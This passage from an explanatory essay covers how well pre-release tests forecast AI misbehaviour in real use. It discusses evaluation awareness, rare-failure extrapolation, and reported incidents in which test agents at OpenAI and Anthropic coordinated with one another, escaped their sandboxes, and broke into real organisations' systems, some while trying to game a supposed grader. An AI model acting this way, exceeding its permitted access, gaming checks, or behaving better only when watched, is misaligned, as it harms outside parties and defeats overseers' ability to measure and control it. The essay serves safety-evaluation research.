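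When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this way, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. However, the tasks came only from employees at one company and only from cases with a complete record of the code. The researchers also give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but do not compare them with its later behaviour, so the method's accuracy for a new agent remains untested in this setting.

### Whether the model can tell

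A forecast made before release can also go wrong if the model detects that it is being tested. To measure this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model classify finished conversations as tests or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

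| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62 to 76% |

The model mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly because users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It recognised actual tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions. It identified even ordinary tests of ability, like a public set of programming problems, almost every time.

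These figures are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not distinguish replayed chats from real ones. They may not carry over to later models, since two of the three measures depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the testing organisation Apollo as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised a test. Replayed conversations might avoid that problem, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with Astra to find out.

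A realistic simulation also doesn't expose every deceptive model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular sign, like the news from 2032 in Hilton's example. If that sign is missing from both last month's chats and this month's, the forecast will be correct even though the model would still misbehave once the sign appeared.

### A replication with public conversations

OpenAI's records are private, so outside researchers cannot use them to repeat the study. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Predictions from WildChat differed from the rates observed in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions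 from recent private records. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models. Forecasts from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95 percent of the time. The old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, although the original models in those conversations could not have shown this behavior.

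The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two numbers must come from different measures. Larger errors in the six categories are still plausible, since about two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

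They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies by how often a judge model found anything wrong with a reply. For the 11 models that appear in both lists, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, the tool that AISI used for its supply-chain scenarios. This is surprising, because Petri's invented scenarios are meant to provoke serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Perhaps models that are more often careless are also more prone to serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that common faults, like overconfidence or poor judgement about refusals, also largely determine Petri's overall scores. If so, the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

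Both authors also worked on the original study, and they checked WildChat against the same kind of private data. The replication therefore tests whether the method works with other prefixes, but it does not independently check the observed rates.

### Changes larger than one release

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out within about four months, in the same product and for largely the same users. Small steps like these are the easiest case for a method that relies on recent history. Williams and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a "step-change" in what models can do.

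WildChat gives some idea of the effect of a longer gap between the records and the new model. After two to three years, forecasts for chat were still useful, and their average error had grown by less than half. Forecasts for agents deteriorated, but in that case the old records also covered a different kind of work. So the age of the records seems to matter less than whether they contain the kind of work the new model will do.

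Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that replaying recorded chats gives a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies. The new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account. People use it for this in 5 percent of conversations, and in those it fails 1,000 times per 100,000 replies. The overall rate is then about 60 per 100,000, six times the forecast, even if the forecast was perfect for every kind of conversation in the records. Replaying more conversations would not help, because nobody had asked the old model to manage a bank account.

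At the end of September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", which it describes as always-on agents, to Astra's system card. Before dots launched, an evaluator could have replayed chats and coding tasks, but not the daily use of an always-on agent. OpenAI had already used a Codex simulation as safety evidence for Astra. Six days after publishing the card, it added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

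A small trial release can produce the first records of a new kind of use, but these would come from early users, who may be more careful or more adventurous than later ones.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even when a replay uses the right distribution, behaviours can be measured only if they occur in it. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

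In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a test in which none occurs. They start from f(x) for a single query, which Angell and colleagues also estimate, and call it the query's elicitation probability. A query that got a harmless answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in fifty, and counting failures does not capture this difference.

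Most of the danger usually lies with the few queries that have the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. The researchers want to know Q(100,000), for example, from a test with 1,000 queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of queries above a high score falls exponentially. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

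ln S(ψ) = a · ψ + b, with a negative

Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one query in n reaches, and reversing the conversion gives the probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first of these with the wrong sign for b.) The researchers found a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent of the time.

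Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a program can calculate without sampling. With 900 queries as the test and 90,000 as the deployment, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the settings they tried. The forecasts were too low, which is the unsafe direction, in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72 percent of cases.

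They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer anywhere in a deployment, which can be high even if no query is particularly dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

In another experiment, the queries were 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts for the worst instructions had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

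These forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because the researchers drew both sets from one pool. They say they did not study shifts between test and deployment, and they point out that attackers adapt to a model and users take new models into new settings. They also did not forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, although they expect the method to extend further.

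The method can also miss a failure with a separate cause, even when the distributions match. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a cue that makes a model with a proxy goal fail 95 percent of the time. A test with 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query. Its ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them would not reflect the cue's effect. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves. The extrapolation works if the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones already in the test. That assumption is reasonable for attempts to talk a model out of a refusal but doubtful for a hidden goal.

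### What the three views can claim

People who think a failure rate is sound for stated conditions could cite telephone exchanges a year ago, and they now have their best evidence from a general-purpose system. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, differences between what users wrote to GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5.4 caused errors of no more than about a factor of 2.5. These people would have to weaken their claim if a simulation's estimates were still off by a factor of ten or more, despite a faithful environment, after a release that gave users new things to do.

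Critics can answer that neither study tested a model in situations that its users had not yet created. A few months before the forecasting results, Sheahan (2026) wrote in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Calculator hacking is a difficult case for this position, because it was new in GPT-5.1 and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit in retrospect.

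The same researchers later audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. If so, the result rules out new behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. The critics' case would be weaker if audits before several major releases caught every new misaligned behaviour that users later met. It would be much stronger if a faithful replay missed a new misaligned behaviour that became common after launch.

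The poor results of Challenging Prompts are a caution for anyone who wants to widen P. That test concentrates on difficult cases, but without weights to convert its results back to ordinary use, it predicted less accurately whether rates would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling with past traffic as P. A successful forecast of failures much rarer than one in 200,000 would show that this can work. The method would not help with failures that depend on a new ability because, as the researchers note, old prefixes may never require that ability, however the evaluator weights them.

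## Whether the agent's own behaviour changes the conditions

Butler and Finelli assumed that a program's inputs arrive at random. A telephone exchange handles a tester's call as it handles a customer's, and the way it handles one call has little effect on which calls come next. An AI agent, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, and over a long task its own actions determine much of the input it receives later. In either case, an evaluator could sample users' requests perfectly and still report the wrong failure rate.

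### When the agent recognises a test

When evaluators list the features of a scenario x, they seldom include whether it is a test. Every scenario in an evaluation is a test, whereas those the agent meets in use are not, so P gives no weight to any scenario the agent will meet in use. This does no harm if the agent can't tell the difference or behaves the same way either way.

In an invented example, an agent never fails on runs it classifies as tests, and fails on 2 percent of all other runs. It classifies 95 percent of the evaluator's runs and 5 percent of real tasks as tests.

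| | Evaluation | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs the agent takes for tests | 95% | 5% |
| Failure rate in those runs | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate in the other runs | 2% | 2% |
| **Overall failure rate** | **0.1%** | **1.9%** |

The agent fails 19 times as often in use as in the evaluation. The earlier bound for proxy goals also applies here, with unrecognised tests in place of distinguishing scenarios. If the agent recognises a share r of test runs, its failure rate in the rest, f₀, is at most p/(1 − r), where p is the measured failure rate. With a measured rate of 0.1 percent, f₀ could be as high as 2 percent if the agent recognises 95 percent of tests, and as high as 100 percent if it recognises 99.9 percent.

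A falling failure rate can mislead if the agent has become better at recognising tests. Suppose an agent never fails in tests it recognises but fails in 2 percent of the runs it believes are real. If further training raised the share of tests it recognises from 50 to 95 percent and changed nothing else, the measured failure rate would drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but its failure rate in runs it believes are real would still be 2 percent.

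An evaluator who knew which runs the agent had recognised as tests could calculate f₀ from the others, but it is hard to find out which runs those are. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is a test doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while answering the original prompt. A model's written reasoning may not mention the test either. Recognised and unrecognised runs may also differ in other ways. For example, short, artificial tasks might be both easier to recognise and easier to do.

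### Experiments on awareness

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that models which spontaneously write that they are in a test also tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. This is only an association. A crude request for help with a crime might cause both the remark and the refusal.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reasoning about being in a test changes how often a model takes covert actions, in which it deliberately hides or distorts information. They added this reasoning to the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, or removed it. According to the review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), reasoning about a test lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement measured after training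 models against covert actions may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. The same review reports that models also mentioned tests much more often after training that aimed only to make them more capable. A developer could therefore see a lower failure rate in a new model only because it reasons about tests more often.

Other experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal activity that represents test awareness in several models. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied by model. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared answers in which open-weight reasoning models had mentioned a test with answers in which they hadn't, and also wrote the beginning of the models' reasoning themselves. Mentioning a test had at most a small effect on the answers.

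These results don't necessarily conflict. The experiments used different models, and a model might hide information less often in a test while answering benchmark questions as usual. A model might also recognise a test without saying so, in which case deleting a sentence about the test may leave the recognition, and its effect on behaviour, intact. Another finding in the same review fits this explanation, since models trained on invented documents about how evaluations work got safer scores on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

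So the large gap in the invented example is possible, but nobody has shown it is typical. A model might also behave worse when it treats a situation as unreal, since no one would get hurt. The evaluation would then overstate the failure rate.

### How actions produce later inputs

A simple model shows how an agent's actions affect its later inputs. A run begins in a state s₀ drawn from P, which here covers only starting conditions. At each step t, the agent chooses action a with probability π(a | s), where s is the current state. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Let d_t(s) be the probability that the run is in state s at step t. Then d₀ = P, and

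d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a d_t(s) · π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

The formula depends on the agent's policy π at every step after the start. P alone determines only the starting distribution d₀, so two agents with the same P and the same environment T can have different distributions over later states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents get the same impossible task. At each step, each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way out of its permitted workspace. Agent A has a 50 percent chance of giving up at each step, and agent B has a 5 percent chance. If an agent gives up with probability q per step, its chance of ever getting out is 0.01/(0.01 + q), which is about 2 percent for A and 17 percent for B. The agents start in the same state and are equally likely to find a way out at any given step, but B gets out more often because it keeps going for longer.

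The formula for the failure rate still holds. If the evaluator runs agent B from start to finish in an accurate simulator, f(s₀) already includes the effects of everything B does. But an evaluator who stopped each run after ten steps would see B leave the workspace in only 8 percent of runs, and one who tested B on situations recorded from A's runs would rarely see what B does outside it. A simulator could also be inaccurate in states that B reaches but its designers didn't expect.

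Engineers have long dealt with milder versions of this problem. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, by simulating whole encounters, in which each instruction moved the aircraft and so changed the system's next input. But two simulated aircraft can reach only certain positions and speeds. An agent with a computer can write files, change its tools and contact other machines, so its designers must foresee far more states.

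### The agents that OpenAI tested

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had assumed that the agents could not reach the open internet or communicate with one another, and that the tasks had solutions.

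The third assumption was false from the start. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents made the other two assumptions false by communicating through a shared internal service, getting onto the internet and breaking into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a contractor from Redwood Research. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. No distribution over tasks would contain these messages, because other agents wrote them during the test. OpenAI says that the messages took the models outside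 their typical training distribution.

Unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the exchange, like agent B in the example.

The 700 agents should not count as 700 independent failures. METR found that 533 agents had been reading the messages for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The upper bound of 3/n after n runs without a failure assumes that the runs are independent. An evaluator who had tested 1,200 agents one at a time might have learned how often an agent looks for other agents, but not what it does once hundreds of them are asking for help.

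Knowing that they were being tested also made the agents behave worse. They believed that an automated grader would read the record of each run to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not used such a grader. According to METR, the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the supposed grader worked.

The case is good evidence about capability. The agents got past security controls, and METR judges that together they reached some milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone. The case also supports a limited claim about goals. The agents were trying to get a passing score by forbidden means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

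That isn't clearly goal misgeneralization of the kind seen in the coin game, where the reward was correct. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment. It also found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Earlier agents had also changed the training conditions. They began leaving one another messages in May, and the research model trained while that channel was open.

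The incident also does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the agents ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. It also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and acknowledges that the model may have made errors or misled the investigators.

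### The agents that Anthropic tested

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had assumed that the models had no internet access, and its prompts told them so, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

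Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

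To check the models' stated beliefs, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from various points and edited the evidence in front of the model. This tests directly whether belief in a simulation affects behaviour, and the results differed by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it wasn't made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
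- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

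Mythos 5's false belief therefore explains less than it first seemed to. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they were shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the preceding context. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing, and that the model was reckless.

The test was misconfigured in all four incidents. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July are little evidence of new capabilities, since the models used basic techniques. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. One could still describe "complete the task" as a proxy for "complete the task without harming outsiders", because both goals require the same behaviour in a properly sealed test. That is an interpretation, however, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. The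 assessment so far is Anthropic's own, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Putting both effects into the simulation

Someone who trusts simulation can reply that these problems call for a better simulator, which the mathematics does not rule out. The evaluator can vary the signs of a test if the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. If the agent's actions affect its later inputs, the evaluator can run it for as long as its users would and let the environment respond.

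The simplest solution to test awareness is a test that the agent can't distinguish from real use, as GPT-5.2 could not distinguish replayed chats from real ones. Long tasks with tools give an agent more chances to notice something odd, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The 30 percent rate could therefore be far too high for real systems, or about right if the statement was an excuse. An evaluator can't find out by connecting the agent to real targets, because a failure would then harm someone.

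Another option is to directly change the agent's belief about whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add a certain kind of label to its code in tests but not in use. Steering its internal activity toward "deployment" made it add the labels less often. The researchers knew how this model would behave in use because they had trained that behaviour. With an ordinary model, they would have to show that steering changed its belief about being tested without changing anything else that affects failure. To calculate a failure rate for real use, they would also need to know how often users' tasks look like tests.

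For long tasks, the simulator has to respond realistically wherever the agent goes, including places its designers meant to be out of reach. To simulate a working internet connection when the instructions say there is none, someone would have to think of that combination first. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It says it had never tested an exercise with such mixed signals before, and that other gaps probably remain.

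Real use can reveal some of what a simulator leaves out. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence depends on someone noticing the incidents. The January case involved an early version of the same model in an evaluation, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it.

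When agents can affect one another, the evaluator also has to simulate them together, so each run is a whole group of agents. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one group in 1,000 would organise an attack, the evaluator has to run about 3,000 groups and see no attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. Even at 10,000 agents per group, the evaluator would need 30 million agent runs, and many of the July agents ran for days.
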